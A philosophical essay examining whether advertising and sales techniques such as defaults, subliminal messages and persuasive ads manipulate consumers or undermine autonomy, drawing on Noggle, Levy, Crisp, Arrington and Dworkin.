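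Gorin's definition gives a strange result when applied to a shop. Suppose an assistant shows a customer accurate figures proving that one kettle is cheaper to run, but does so only for the commission. He believes that she has good reason to buy it, but that reason isn't what motivates him, so on Gorin's definition he has manipulated her, even though she reasoned well. The result depends on his motives rather than her control over her choice. The definition's last clause also raises the earlier problem, since, as Cohen objects, a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either.

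### Mistakes and misused agency

Robert Noggle's account is more useful for judging the buyer's side. His *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. Trickery introduces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or too much attention to something unimportant. Pressure introduces a different mistake, akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. On an earlier version, which Cohen quotes, a non-rational influence is judged by whether the influencer is trying to put the other person in a better or worse position to decide. The photograph of the lung passes this test if it gives the smoker a truer sense of the danger.

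Noggle's account distinguishes between shoppers at the supermarket till whom the other definitions treat alike. A dieter who takes a chocolate bar while judging that she shouldn't has made an akratic mistake, which the display helped to cause, but a woman who likes to allow herself a treat has made no mistake. The same display may therefore subvert one customer's reasoning but not another's, and the shop can at most know roughly how many of each it serves.

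Cohen doubts that manipulation always requires a mistake. Noggle argues that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts salad at eye level, because they then respond to a feature that has nothing to do with the merits of the food. Cohen replies that any creature with limited attention has to favour what is in front of it, and that someone with a short lunch break is sensible to take the first decent thing she sees. This seems right to me for lunch, but the reply is weaker for a mortgage, where a few more minutes of looking could save thousands of pounds.

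In another of Cohen's cases, a beggar follows a family and waits until they enter an expensive chocolate shop to ask the father for money. The father's hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching, and luxury chocolates look bad beside the beggar's need. He gives, and since he believes in giving to people in need, he has acted on his own values and made no mistake. Cohen still concludes that the beggar has manipulated him. A shop does much the same when it invites customers to round up their bill for charity just as they are paying for something frivolous. The beggar may have manipulated the father, but it is hard to see what self-government the father has lost. Cohen has since argued, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, that not all manipulation disrespects autonomy.

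Massimo Renzo (2025) gives the most explicit alternative to bypassing. Renzo argues that manipulation depends on the victim's capacity to act for reasons and exploits it, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. She either does something she has no good reason to do or does the right thing for the wrong reason. For example, an airline might falsely warn a passenger that only two seats remain. She reasons that scarce seats sell quickly and that she needs to travel, so she should book now. Nothing is wrong with the inference, and the airline depends on her making it. If she needed to book that day anyway, she has done what she had reason to do, but the airline has still given her a bad reason for doing it.

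That describes many sales techniques better than the idea that sellers bypass the buyer's reasoning. It also counts against step 2 as stated, because a false scarcity warning works through the passenger's reasoning.

### Which reasons count?

All of these accounts need a standard for responding well to reasons. The Stanford entry lists several kinds of reasons, including objective, subjective, prudential, moral and ecological ones, and notes that we can hardly evaluate such an account until its defenders say which kind they mean.

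Whether we judge a customer's reasons by the facts or by her beliefs matters even in ordinary purchases. Suppose a shop sells a £60 warranty on a washing machine that has a one in ten chance of needing a £300 repair while the warranty lasts. The warranty is worth £30 on average, so on the facts it is a bad buy. But the customer believes the chance is one in four, which would make it worth £75. An assistant mentions the warranty twice, smiling, and the customer buys it. The smile helped lead her into a mistake if we go by the facts, but it helped her do what she already had reason to do if we go by her beliefs. And if an uninsured washing machine would keep her awake at night, £60 might be a fair price even on the facts. So people who agree about everything that happened in the shop can still disagree about whether the assistant made her respond badly to her reasons.

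Noggle's original solution was to use the influencer's own standards. As *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* summarizes it, an influencer manipulates another person when they intentionally make that person's attitudes fit less well with the norms the influencer endorses. This avoids a long argument about what is rational. It also fits the way we talk about lying, which depends on what the speaker believes.

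The influencer's own standards are a poor test of the buyer's autonomy, though. Suppose two market traders use the same patter to sell copper bracelets as a cure for arthritis. One believes the bracelets work, and the other thinks they are worthless. By the influencer's standards, only the second trader manipulates anyone, even though both traders' customers reason equally badly and buy the same bracelet. Hanna prefers objective standards, which treat the two sets of customers alike, but this view requires an account of what those standards are.

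Since personal autonomy is government by one's own values, the most natural standard is probably the reasons a buyer would recognize given her own values and true beliefs. By that standard, buying the warranty would be a mistake for most customers, though perhaps not for the worrier. The drawback is that we can no longer tell whether a technique subverts reason by examining the technique alone, because we also have to know what the buyer cares about.

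### Automatic responses to reasons

The argument so far has assumed that fast, automatic responses are not reasoning. Neil Levy rejects that assumption in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). For Levy, a mental process counts as reasoning if its function is to make us respond to considerations according to their real force, even if it is fast or unconscious. Our responses to defaults and frames usually pass this test because we take them as implicit recommendations. When a pension scheme enrols its members at a certain saving rate, for example, a new employee may infer that somebody competent thinks the rate sensible. It is not irrational to follow advice, even when we would have chosen differently without it.

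Levy's best example comes from a 2005 study of lung specialists by Scott Aberegg and colleagues. In one group, 54 per cent said they would order a scan for a patient. In another group, who were told that someone had already ordered the scan, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision to order a scan is evidence that the patient needs one. That is a good reply, but the figures would be the same if some of the specialists had simply not bothered to cancel the scan.

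Levy gives a similar explanation for why people rely more on defaults when they are tired or distracted. He argues that people who can't think clearly should give more weight to advice. This is persuasive for a patient who follows a doctor's suggestion at the end of a long day, but much less so for a tired shopper, because her adviser earns money when she takes the advice.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, challenges Levy with cases where the influence highlights a bad consideration. For example, a tobacco company can draw attention to the fact that attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy its cigarettes. Levy answers that the reasoning process has misfired in such cases. Parmer objects that we can't tell a misfire from normal working until we know more about what the process is, and that calling it fast and effortless only describes its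 symptoms.

Parmer suggests that these processes follow heuristics, which are simple rules for deciding based on only some of the available considerations. One such rule is to do nothing if you lack the information to make an informed choice, and another is to take the first option that is good enough. These are often good rules, and people can drop them when they see a better way to decide. A traveller who has already compared insurance policies doesn't need the first rule, and will probably untick the box. But Parmer also warns that a seller can design a choice so that people who reason well by such rules serve the seller's ends. Although Parmer and Renzo are on opposite sides of the debate, this warning is close to Renzo's idea, since a seller can rely more on our automatic reasoning the better it is.

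On Andreas Schmidt's "ecological" view, which Douglas sets out in detail, a heuristic is rational to the extent that it reliably helps the person using it to achieve her ends in that type of environment. For example, buying a brand you have heard of is sensible where bad products disappear quickly and only decent ones become well known, but less so where a firm can become well known by advertising heavily. Douglas notes that it is difficult to decide how narrowly to describe the environment. Whether a heuristic counts as rational may depend on whether the environment is described as "choosing food", "choosing food in a shop" or "choosing food at this shop's till".

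Douglas also thinks that the ecological defence proves too much. Suppose prisoners drink too little water, and the staff openly spray the canteen with a hormone that makes them thirsty. Thirst normally serves our ends, and here it leads the prisoners to drink a healthier amount. So by Schmidt's standard the spray neither works through an irrational process nor makes the prisoners less rational. Most people would still deny that the staff were treating the prisoners as rational agents. A cinema that released the same hormone to mildly dehydrated customers before the interval would be using a chemical to do what Vicary claimed to have done with a projector. I doubt that the ecological defence would satisfy those customers.

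In *Nudging and Autonomy*, Engelen and Nys (2019) call heuristics "a-rational" because the requirements of rationality apply to people and their beliefs, preferences and actions, not to heuristics. Unlike Levy, they therefore don't claim that nudges give reasons. Instead, they object that critics of nudging set too high a standard for autonomy. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch had argued that any pushing other than rational persuasion diminishes people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Engelen and Nys reply that if autonomy required reflection throughout, most of our day-to-day decisions would not be autonomous, even when nobody was nudging us.

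Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, likewise denies that bypassing a person's reasoning always threatens autonomy. Blumenthal-Barby divides non-argumentative influence into a reason-bypassing kind, such as framing and defaults, and a reason-countering kind, such as social pressure, which people usually notice. But the same influence can change category with its setting. Telling people that 86 per cent of the population wear seat belts may prime them without their realizing it, while a workplace day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers openly pressures those who didn't get one. A "bestseller" label on a kettle is harder still to classify, because it can act as a cue or as pressure and is also some evidence that the kettle is good. Blumenthal-Barby proposes that we stop expecting the categories to settle the moral question and instead ask whether the influence burdens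 the person's options, whether she knows about it, what she would think of it, and what she could reasonably expect from someone in that relationship to her.

### Two ticked boxes

Levy's defence is easiest to assess by comparing two travel agencies whose websites look identical. Each shows a pre-ticked box for medical insurance. The careful agency ticks it for customers whose destination and age suggest they are likely to need cover. The other ticks it for everyone, because insurance pays a good commission.

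Suppose that half of each agency's customers would benefit from the insurance. The careful agency isn't perfect, and ticks the box for 80 per cent of those who would benefit and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't. A customer who sees the tick can then work out the chance that the insurance would benefit her:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The careful agency's tick raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent, so it is good evidence. A customer who leaves it alone because "they probably know" has responded to a reason, even if she did so in half a second. The other agency adds the tick whatever the customer needs, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. A customer who trusts this tick as much as the careful agency's is 30 percentage points too confident.

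Her thinking is the same in both cases, and her reason isn't bypassed in either. But the commission-seeking agency has given her something that only looks like advice. Levy accepts that sellers can use defaults in this way, and says that they then subvert autonomy by giving bad reasons, much as liars do. I think that is what happens to this customer. Levy's defence therefore covers only those commercial defaults that carry honest advice. A seller may give honest advice and earn a commission on it, but the defence no longer applies if the wish for commission leads the seller to tick the box regardless of the customer's needs.

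But not everyone who keeps the insurance takes the tick as advice. Some people see it, assume it is there for the agency's benefit, and leave it because they can't face another decision. Others never see it. For them, the process is the same whichever agency they use, although the careful agency's customers are more likely to end up with insurance they need.

### What remains of step 2

The different meanings give the following verdicts on ordinary techniques, assuming in each case that the technique works at all:

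| Technique | No input from deliberation? | Escapes awareness? | Adds a non-rational factor? | Induces a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal brand name | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Not if the buyer wanted the drink anyway |
| Film star beside a perfume | No | The star doesn't, but the effect may | Yes | If the buyer takes glamour for quality |
| Chocolate at the till | Rarely | The display doesn't, but the effect may | Usually | For the dieter, but not for the contented treat-buyer |
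| Pre-ticked insurance | Only if the buyer never sees it | Sometimes | Not if it is honest advice | If it only looks like advice |
| Decoy subscription | No | Often | Usually | If the buyer sees a bargain that isn't one |
| Repeated jingle | No | The jingle doesn't, but the effect may | Usually | If the buyer takes familiarity for quality |

Only the "no input" column comes close to drawing a clear line, and in that sense step 2 is false of nearly everything shops do. The "non-rational factor" column makes step 2 true of most of these techniques, but also of the smile and the interview suit. With awareness, the answer depends on what the buyer has to be aware of. Asking about mistakes gives the most believable answers by bringing in the buyer's values and a disputed standard of good reasons, which means that hardly any technique gets a plain yes or no.

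One could try to repair the definition by requiring sufficient reasoning. Cass Sunstein, for example, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition no longer counts the smile as manipulative. But Cohen points out that what counts as sufficient depends on the prevailing norms for that kind of interaction, which differ between a street market and a pharmacy. Cohen takes this as one sign that manipulation has no sharp boundary.

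The argument for "always" also uses the word "reasoning" in two steps, and it is valid only if the word means the same thing in both. If reasoning means conscious weighing, step 2 is true almost by definition, because non-reflective influences are those that work without it. But step 1 then implies that anyone who buys a loaf of bread out of habit fails to act autonomously. If reasoning also includes quick responses to good evidence, step 1 is much more plausible, but step 2 is no longer true of every non-reflective influence. For example, the traveller who leaves the careful agency's box ticked doesn't consciously weigh anything, but she keeps the insurance because of a sound reason to think she needs it.

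## Testing whether the consumer accepts the resulting desire

A shopper may reason badly about a purchase, or hardly at all, and still be content with the desire that led to it. On Frankfurt's model, her acceptance of that desire makes the choice her own. Arrington used this model to defend advertising, and Crisp (1987) answered him point by point in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Advertising* calls their exchange the classic text of the debate.

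The dispute concerns repetition, subliminal messages and puffery (fanciful or exaggerated claims, often aimed at wishes the buyer hardly knows she has). For example, Revlon promised that a cosmetic colour called Pongo Peach would be the wearer's "adventure in paradise". Crisp calls all three techniques "persuasive" advertising, as opposed to informative advertising. Both philosophers also believed a version of Vicary's cinema story in which the flashed messages sold ice cream, so their arguments about subliminal advertising matter only if such advertising works. They divide autonomy into the same four notions and ask whether advertising interferes with each.

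### Autonomous desire

Arrington imagines seeing a commercial for Grecian Formula 16, which darkens greying hair, and suddenly wanting to look young again. The commercial caused the desire, but he follows Hayek in denying that an outside cause makes a desire foreign. He had not always liked Erik Satie's music, but his liking for it was his own as soon as he felt it. A desire is foreign when the person who feels it refuses to identify with it, like a kleptomaniac who seeks treatment for the urge to steal. A first-order desire is autonomous if the person has a second-order desire to keep and satisfy it.

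He thinks that most desires induced by advertising pass this test, because buyers fully accept them. The "most vivid demonstration" is that he often returns to the same product "over and over again, without regret or remorse". When he stops buying something, it is more often because the desire has faded than because he disapproves of it. He applies the same reasoning to subliminal advertising. A hidden message might stir a subconscious desire that fits his conscious ones, and then he has no reason to disown it. If the desire doesn't fit and he acts on it, he agrees that the advertiser has violated his autonomy. In this report's terms, that shows only that the advertiser diminished his autonomy.

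His own shopping is a counterexample to his claim about repeat purchases. A commercial for A-1 Steak Sauce ran so often that it destroyed his taste for hamburger. But he still remembers the name whenever he is at the grocer's, assumes that anything so heavily advertised must be good, and usually buys a bottle. Later in the paper, he cites his desire for the sauce as one he disowns. So a person can keep buying a product without accepting the desire for it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict does the same, and probably buys more regularly than a satisfied customer. If anything shows acceptance, it is the absence of regret, which sales records don't measure.

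Crisp replies that repeat purchase may show only that advertising has been "supremely efficient" at giving people desires they can't even try to resist, because they don't know where the desires came from. That is possible, but satisfied customers would also buy again, so repeat purchases don't support Crisp either.

Habit is a third explanation. Ehrenberg's *Repetitive Advertising and the Consumer* argues that people first become aware of a product, then perhaps try it, and finally may develop a habit of buying it, and that there is no evidence of advertising working by strong persuasion or manipulation. A shopper with such a habit may have judged the product good when she first tried it and not thought about it since. Her purchases alone don't reveal whether she still wants it for its qualities, but her response when it gets worse may show this. Noggle's (1995) *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned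 Desire* describes experiments in which rats learned to go after food that the experimenters later tainted. Some rats could work out that they should now avoid it, but those that had learned through much more repetition went for it anyway. A shopper who still buys the same muesli months after the maker halved the raisins resembles the rats trained with more repetition, while one who switches brands within a fortnight was probably buying it because she liked it.

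### The desire not to be manipulated

Crisp's main argument, which doesn't depend on repeat purchases, is that people commonly have a strong second-order desire that others not manipulate them unawares and "for no good reason". Any desire produced purely by persuasive advertising conflicts with this one, and so fails Arrington's own test however much the buyer likes the product. Crisp contrasts the advertiser with a skilled actor, whose body language affects the audience without their noticing. The audience accepts this because it is essential to the entertainment, and they can still judge the acting. In a market, buyers are supposed to compare products on their merits, so Crisp holds that they will repudiate any manipulation there as being for no good reason. If the cinema's customers had learned of the hidden messages, he expects that they would still have craved ice cream but would no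 longer have accepted the craving, and would have resented the management.

However, a woman who learns of the trick may be furious with the manager without disowning her desire, and may still be glad that she had an ice cream on a hot evening. She probably has several relevant second-order desires, including a wish to enjoy small pleasures without examining them. On Frankfurt's model, what matters is which desire she wants to act on, and learning about the trick need not change that. Crisp's argument works only if the wish not to be manipulated always overrides her other second-order desires. His best support is that nobody would let another person make all their decisions, even in return for great gains in everything else they value. Most people would refuse, but someone who refuses may still not much mind how she came to want an ice cream.

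Some people say that they have no desire to avoid being manipulated. Crisp replies that perhaps human beings ought to have this desire, and that lacking it is evidence of profound manipulation. This may be true of someone who grew up in a cult that taught her to welcome being manipulated, but it is much less plausible for everyone who doesn't mind background music in shops. The reply also changes the test from what the buyer accepts to what she should accept. And it is hard to see what could count as evidence of acceptance if neither returning to a product nor being untroubled by its advertising does.

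The phrase "for no good reason" makes it more plausible that people have the desire Crisp describes, but it also means that some manipulation doesn't violate that desire. Suppose a gym plays fast music because it makes members run harder, and many of them never notice the effect. The owners do this for profit, but most members would probably call that a good reason and complain if the music stopped. So a business can influence people without their knowledge and without violating the desire. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth bases his revision of Crisp's argument on the same phrase.

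A reader commenting on Crisp's *A World Without Advertising* (2012) asked whether it could be permissible to subvert our autonomy to benefit people who need aid. Feeding the hungry is a good reason and may justify a charity's method, but it doesn't make the donor's choice more autonomous. If a photograph made him give by appealing to guilt he was unaware of, he governed his choice no better than the ice cream buyers in the story governed theirs.

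### Rational desire and choice

Advertising may make people want things they would not want if they knew the facts. Arrington answers that nobody knows all the facts about any product, so if rational desire required this, no desire would be rational. Only some of the available facts are relevant, and which ones depends on what the buyer already wants. Someone choosing a car, for example, needs to know about only some of its engineering features. Arrington therefore treats a desire as rational when it rests on information about how to satisfy the desires a person already has.

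Arrington thinks that people who buy Pongo Peach want a feeling of adventure, not a literal adventure. He calls such feelings "subjective effects" and says they are real and that many customers get them. He draws on Theodore Levitt of Harvard Business School, who argued that people buy cosmetics for hope and adventure, and that customers would be less pleased by advertisements that described cosmetics merely as lotions and powders. If a product doesn't produce the promised feeling, people are unlikely to buy it again, and it eventually leaves the market.

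Crisp makes two replies. First, the promised effects often don't occur. A man who darkens his hair is unlikely to be promoted or surrounded by admirers, and suggesting otherwise is plain deception. Second, even when they do occur, the advertisement may have worked through an unconscious desire, which the buyer can't weigh against anything. Crisp asks us to imagine a woman explaining that she bought Pongo Peach because advertising had linked it with her unconscious desire for adventure. Nobody would offer this as a good reason. He adds that an advertisement which openly told people with a feeling of adventure to use a certain brand of cosmetics would fail, because the conscious mind is harder to fool.

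She might well say, though, that the colour makes her feel daring and that she enjoys this enough to pay for it. Her motive is then conscious, even if she doesn't know how the advertisement strengthened it. Whether most buyers are like her or like the woman Crisp imagines is a factual question, and his invented slogan doesn't settle it, since it may fail only because it is dull. Crisp is right that people can't weigh motives they are unaware of. But he also says that he chooses a jacket autonomously although he can't explain his tastes. He treats the cosmetics differently because another person has interfered with the buyer's tastes, so this argument too depends on the desire not to be manipulated.

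The economist Philip Nelson (1978) defended advertising without requiring buyers to think well. He argued that heavy advertising is itself indirect information about a product, whatever the content of the advertisements. Advertising a product heavily pays only if people go on buying it, so the most advertised brands are likely to be the better buys. A shopper who believes a celebrity's silly endorsement therefore buys the product she would have chosen after careful thought. Nelson concluded that it is rational to be irrational when doing so leaves the shopper no worse off.

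Crisp objects that this works only if customers judge the product on its merits after buying it. In his view, customers won over by persuasive advertising never chose the product on its merits, so they won't be disappointed if it is worse than its rivals, and they will keep buying it while the advertising continues. He also denies that the irrationality is harmless, since these customers have lost some autonomy. The second point is fair, but the first is exaggerated, since someone who buys a sauce because of a jingle can still dislike the taste.

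Nelson's argument is weaker for products whose quality is hard to judge in use. Arrington applies it to Bayer aspirin, saying that people want an aspirin they can trust and that Bayer's widespread advertising shows them that many other buyers trust it. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2014), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues tested how much of this trust remains among informed buyers by comparing experts with ordinary shoppers in categories where the products are physically alike. They found that pharmacists buying headache remedies chose national brands over shops' own brands only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average consumer. If pharmacists are otherwise like everyone else, at least 17 of every 26 national-brand purchases, or about two thirds, depend on the buyer not knowing what a pharmacist knows. For staples such as salt and sugar, national brands' share of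 spending was 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who weren't chefs. Across many more categories, consumers' mistakes explained a sizable share of the extra price of branded health products, but a much smaller share for most food and drink.

These results help to distinguish the subjective effects Arrington describes. A customer who pays more for branded aspirin may really feel reassured, but only because she believes the brand is better, and the feeling would probably weaken if she learned that it isn't. The woman who feels daring in Pongo Peach can know what is in it and feel just as daring. In Arrington's other example, an Izod shirt with its alligator badge, advertising helps to make the shirt fashionable, and the buyer wants to be in fashion. By Arrington's own standard of relevant information, the case for calling the aspirin purchase rational is much weaker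 than for the other two.

### Free choice

According to Arrington, a person acts freely if she acts for a reason, meaning that she can name considerations that justify the act in her own mind. People who act from habit or whim have no reason in mind, but they still act voluntarily if they would have done otherwise had they known of a reason to. He calls an impulse irresistible only when someone acts on it despite knowing of a good reason not to. In his example, television has made him a compulsive buyer if he buys a Mazda RX-7, a sports car, knowing that his family will then go dangerously short of food. It hasn't if he resists the urge or can afford the car. Only some buyers of the car act compulsively, so he concludes that Mazda's advertising in general doesn't take away free choice. He says the same of subliminal advertising, but grants that a technique that drove everyone to buy Lear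 jets and starve would infringe autonomy.

Arrington concedes more to the critics with this test than he needs to. A dieter who takes the chocolate at the till knows a good reason not to, so on Arrington's test he acts under an irresistible impulse, like the kleptomaniac. Yet many dieters who give in would have held out if their doctor had been behind them in the queue. People who act against their better judgement have often failed to resist an impulse, but that doesn't show the impulse was irresistible.

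Crisp attacks the test's other requirement, that the person can name a reason. He imagines that an Evil Genius has implanted electrodes in his brain and makes him dance a jig. Crisp could still say that he is dancing because he enjoys it, and on Arrington's account this would make the dance free. The example is convincing because people can easily invent reasons for things they did from other causes. But Crisp then argues that persuasive advertising removes the conditions of choice, because choosing usually means weighing reasons. That standard is as strict as the first step of the argument for "always", and habitual purchases fail it with or without advertising.

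### Control or manipulation

According to Arrington, one person controls another's behaviour if and only if three conditions hold:

1. The controller intends the other person to act in a certain way.
2. The intention is causally effective in bringing the act about.
3. The controller intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions of the act are satisfied.

He is unsure whether advertisers meet the first condition. Mazda may merely hope people will buy its car. But if intending something means only wanting it and believing it will happen, a firm with good market research could intend that a certain part of the public buy its car. It wouldn't obviously follow that the firm intends any particular person to do so.

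He relies mainly on the third condition, which he also uses to distinguish brainwashing from liberal education. The brainwasher arranges everything necessary for the victim to believe, whereas the teacher offers material that students may take up if they wish. Advertisers are more like the teacher, because they appeal to a desire for youth, power or adventure that customers already have. They don't create that basic desire, so they don't set out to supply everything the purchase requires.

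Crisp brings back the Evil Genius, who this time exploits a desire his victim already has. In the example, Crisp is the victim and has an unconscious desire for power. The Genius uses the electrodes to link satisfying that desire with dancing the jig, while Crisp believes he is dancing for fun. The Genius didn't create the desire for power, so by Arrington's reasoning he doesn't control Crisp, which is absurd.

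The counterexample refutes Arrington's argument about advertisers, but his definition can survive it. As he explains the third condition, the controller must bring about any necessary conditions that are not already satisfied. The dancer already desires power and the Genius supplies the rest, so on this reading he controls the dancer after all. An advertiser who finds a customer with a taste for adventure still leaves a great deal to chance, such as whether she has any money that week or whether her sister likes the colour on her. Arrington can therefore still argue that most advertisers don't control their customers, since they don't guarantee the result, but he can't base this on their use of desires the customers already have. People can also manipulate others without controlling them in this strong sense. Aylsworth remarks that a Coca-Cola advertisement doesn't make the viewer thirsty,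 but that it would be too strict to conclude that it can't manipulate him.

Crisp instead defines controlling someone as causing him to act for reasons that he could not accept as good or justifiable. A student can learn that her beliefs came from her education and still hold them, whereas a victim of brainwashing could not accept the true explanation of her beliefs and keep them. Crisp's definition captures this difference better than Arrington's third condition, but it is too broad. Suppose a man buys a new car, and his neighbour buys a bigger one out of an envy he would be ashamed to admit. The first man may never have thought about his neighbour, but he has caused him to act for a reason the neighbour could not accept. By Crisp's definition, he has therefore controlled him.

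Arrington tentatively concludes that advertising may in individual cases control behaviour, produce compulsive behaviour, or create wants that are irrational or not truly the consumer's own. He argues that it doesn't do these things "intrinsically or necessarily" and thinks it doesn't do them often. He says the same of subliminal advertising when he discusses desire and free choice, and he leaves open whether the harm to a few people would justify regulation. His claim that advertising doesn't necessarily have these effects survives Crisp's criticism, because at least some customers seem to know what they enjoy about an advertised product and accept wanting it. His claim that the effects are infrequent relies largely on his own shopping. Crisp's opposite conclusion, that persuasive advertising as such overrides autonomy, is no better supported, because it requires every customer to reject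 the resulting desire, and some apparently accept it.

### Desires that contradict the buyer's beliefs

In his early work, Robert Noggle proposes a way to identify foreign desires without asking what second-order desires a person has. In his main example, a psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel a strong urge to bark like a dog at anyone wearing a necktie. Jill feels a similar urge, but she lives in a culture where mourners wear ties and people bark to greet them respectfully. Jill's desire makes sense given what she believes, while Jack's would make sense only if he believed something he doesn't, such as that barking at ties wards off pain.

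Noggle explains Jack's urge by a "quasi-belief", a mental state that helps to produce desires as a belief does. But the person can't detect it by introspection or change it by reasoning, need not be willing to assert it, and doesn't combine it with other beliefs to draw conclusions. Noggle once cut himself while opening a box, and when he started on another box the following week, he jerked his hand away from the knife. He still believed it was safe to use, so he attributes the movement to a quasi-belief that the knife was dangerous. A quasi-belief is discordant if it contradicts something the person believes, and a desire is "alien" if a discordant quasi-belief helped to produce it.

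An experimenter could in principle find out what someone quasi-believes. Noggle imagines a man, Hansel, whose colleague gives him a biscuit whenever he works hard, until he wants to work even without biscuits. If he wants to work more when he is hungry, he has probably acquired the quasi-belief that work brings food, which he may well disbelieve. If hunger makes no difference but he works harder when he needs to feel good about himself, he probably quasi-believes that work improves his self-esteem. If he also believes this, his desire to work is his own. In Aylsworth's commercial example, Ricardo sees a Coca-Cola advertisement and comes to quasi-believe that drinking it will enhance his sex appeal, an idea he would reject if he thought about it. An experimenter could test for this quasi-belief by checking whether he drinks more cola before a date.

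Cunningham (2003), in *Autonomous Consumption*, uses Noggle's theory and Hannah Arendt's theory of cooperative power to argue that advertising does not violate consumers' autonomy, even when advertisers abuse the power society grants them. According to Aylsworth, Cunningham's argument is that advertising doesn't generally create discordant quasi-beliefs. Aylsworth answers that it can. In his example, a social media site studies Maya's psychological profile and plays on her unconscious fears until she buys things she doesn't need, moved by a quasi-belief that they will relieve those fears. Neither measures how often this happens. If it happens at all, Cunningham's conclusion is too strong as a general claim, though it could still be true of most advertising.

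The theory also gives an odd result when an advertisement deceives someone completely. A pharmacist may be acting on an alien desire if she knows that two packets of aspirin are equivalent but buys the brand because she feels uneasy about the cheaper one. A customer who believes that the brand works better has no conflict between belief and quasi-belief, so her desire counts as her own. The more thoroughly an advertiser convinces her, the harder it is to accuse him of giving her an alien desire. Noggle could reply that deceiving people is a separate wrong, as he says of forced conditioning that leaves no discordant quasi-belief. But then the absence of discordant quasi-beliefs doesn't show that a consumer is governing her own choices well.

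The acceptance test separates the dieter at the till, who wishes he didn't want the chocolate, from the woman who likes allowing herself a treat. If her acceptance is genuine, she is a counterexample to the claim that only reasoning can make a choice autonomous. But the test can't establish that her acceptance is genuine, because someone may have manufactured it. Noggle imagines a psychologist who conditions a woman, Gretel, to want to return to his laboratory, where she consents to further conditioning. Her consent fits her desires perfectly, but the psychologist produced that consent too.

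## Testing whether that acceptance was formed independently

Gerald Dworkin's condition of procedural independence excludes any acceptance that results from influences that subvert reflection, so it rules out Gretel's. Sellers have nothing like her psychologist's powers, but advertisers who make people want a product often also try to make them pleased with themselves for wanting it.

### From accepting a desire to being able to question it

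Dworkin's 1976 paper *Autonomy and Behavior Control* raised the possibility that techniques for controlling behaviour differ in how, and how much, they affect autonomy. He thought that autonomous people judge their motives after acquiring them, rather than choosing them from scratch. In a passage that Vice (1999) quotes in the thesis *Personal Autonomy*, he wrote that the autonomous person can "step back and formulate an attitude towards the factors that influence his behavior".

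In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) turned this idea into two requirements. A person must identify with the influences that motivate him, and the process of identification must meet certain procedural constraints. Christman's (1988) survey of the debate, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, quotes Dworkin's "full formula", which excludes any influence that makes the identification "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin added that applying the formula requires distinguishing influences that subvert people's "reflective and critical faculties" from those that "promote and improve them".

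In his 1988 book, *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, Dworkin changed the first requirement. Autonomy became a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. A person no longer had to identify with the desire she acted on, if she could ask whether she did. According to Vice, he had noticed that someone who brainwashes a victim interferes with her ability to accept or reject desires, rather than with her acceptance of one particular desire. People also accept a desire one day and reject it the next, whereas Dworkin wanted to judge how someone lives over a long period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he also wanted to avoid an ambiguity in "identify". Identifying with a desire could mean only admitting that one has it, in which case a resigned addict meets the requirement,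 or it could mean approving of the desire, in which case nobody can be autonomous in a habit they admit to but dislike.

The change affects how we judge the two shoppers at the supermarket till. Under the 1981 formula, the dieter is not autonomous and the contented treat-buyer is, provided nobody tampered with her acceptance. Under the 1988 definition, both have the capacity, and the dieter, whose problem is self-control, has probably used it more than she has. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, reads Dworkin as also requiring that choices come from the capacity. That would count against the dieter again, since he chose the bar against his own reflection.

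Vice objects that a capacity gives people no control over their lives if they never use it. Christman describes a similar case, though for a different purpose. Two parents keep secretly buying clothes for their adolescent daughter and surprising her with them, and they do the same with her car and her home. They leave her ability to evaluate her tastes intact but give her very little chance to use it. Christman concludes that they violate her right to autonomy by treating her as if she couldn't choose adequately. So an influence can make someone's choices less self-governed without damaging their capacity to evaluate them.

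It would be unreasonable to require people to reflect anew before every purchase. Vice sensibly suggests that a person who has already assessed a type of desire can keep acting on it without reassessing it. On this view, a man who buys the same cereal every week needs to have thought about it once and to be able to reconsider if the recipe changes.

### Two ways of acquiring a taste for Burgundy

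Suppose Anna and Ben both want Burgundy and are glad they do, although neither cared about wine a year ago. Anna took an evening course, where she tasted sixty wines without seeing the labels, learned what people mean by acidity and tannin, and discovered that she would pay more for some red Burgundies than for competing wines. Ben spent the year seeing advertisements in which good-looking people in beautiful kitchens open a bottle of Burgundy after a successful day. The advertisements contained no falsehoods and almost no information. He now keeps a few bottles at home and likes being someone who does.

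Anna and Ben both accept the desire, so both pass Arrington's test. Asking whether the desire came from outside doesn't help either, since Anna's teacher influenced her at least as much as the advertisers influenced Ben. Dworkin's condition concerns what each influence did to their ability to judge. Anna's course clearly promoted and improved her critical faculties, because she can now compare a Burgundy with a cheaper wine from the same grape, say what she likes about it, and change her mind. The course could even have led her to decide that Burgundy is overpriced.

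Ben's case is harder. The advertisers gave him both the desire for Burgundy and a standard for approving of that desire, which is that accomplished people drink Burgundy. When he considers whether he is happy to want it, he applies their standard and finds that he is. That resembles what the psychologist did to Gretel. But nothing in the campaign prevented Ben from taking Anna's course, or from deciding that he doesn't care what accomplished people drink. He can probably reflect about as well as he could a year ago.

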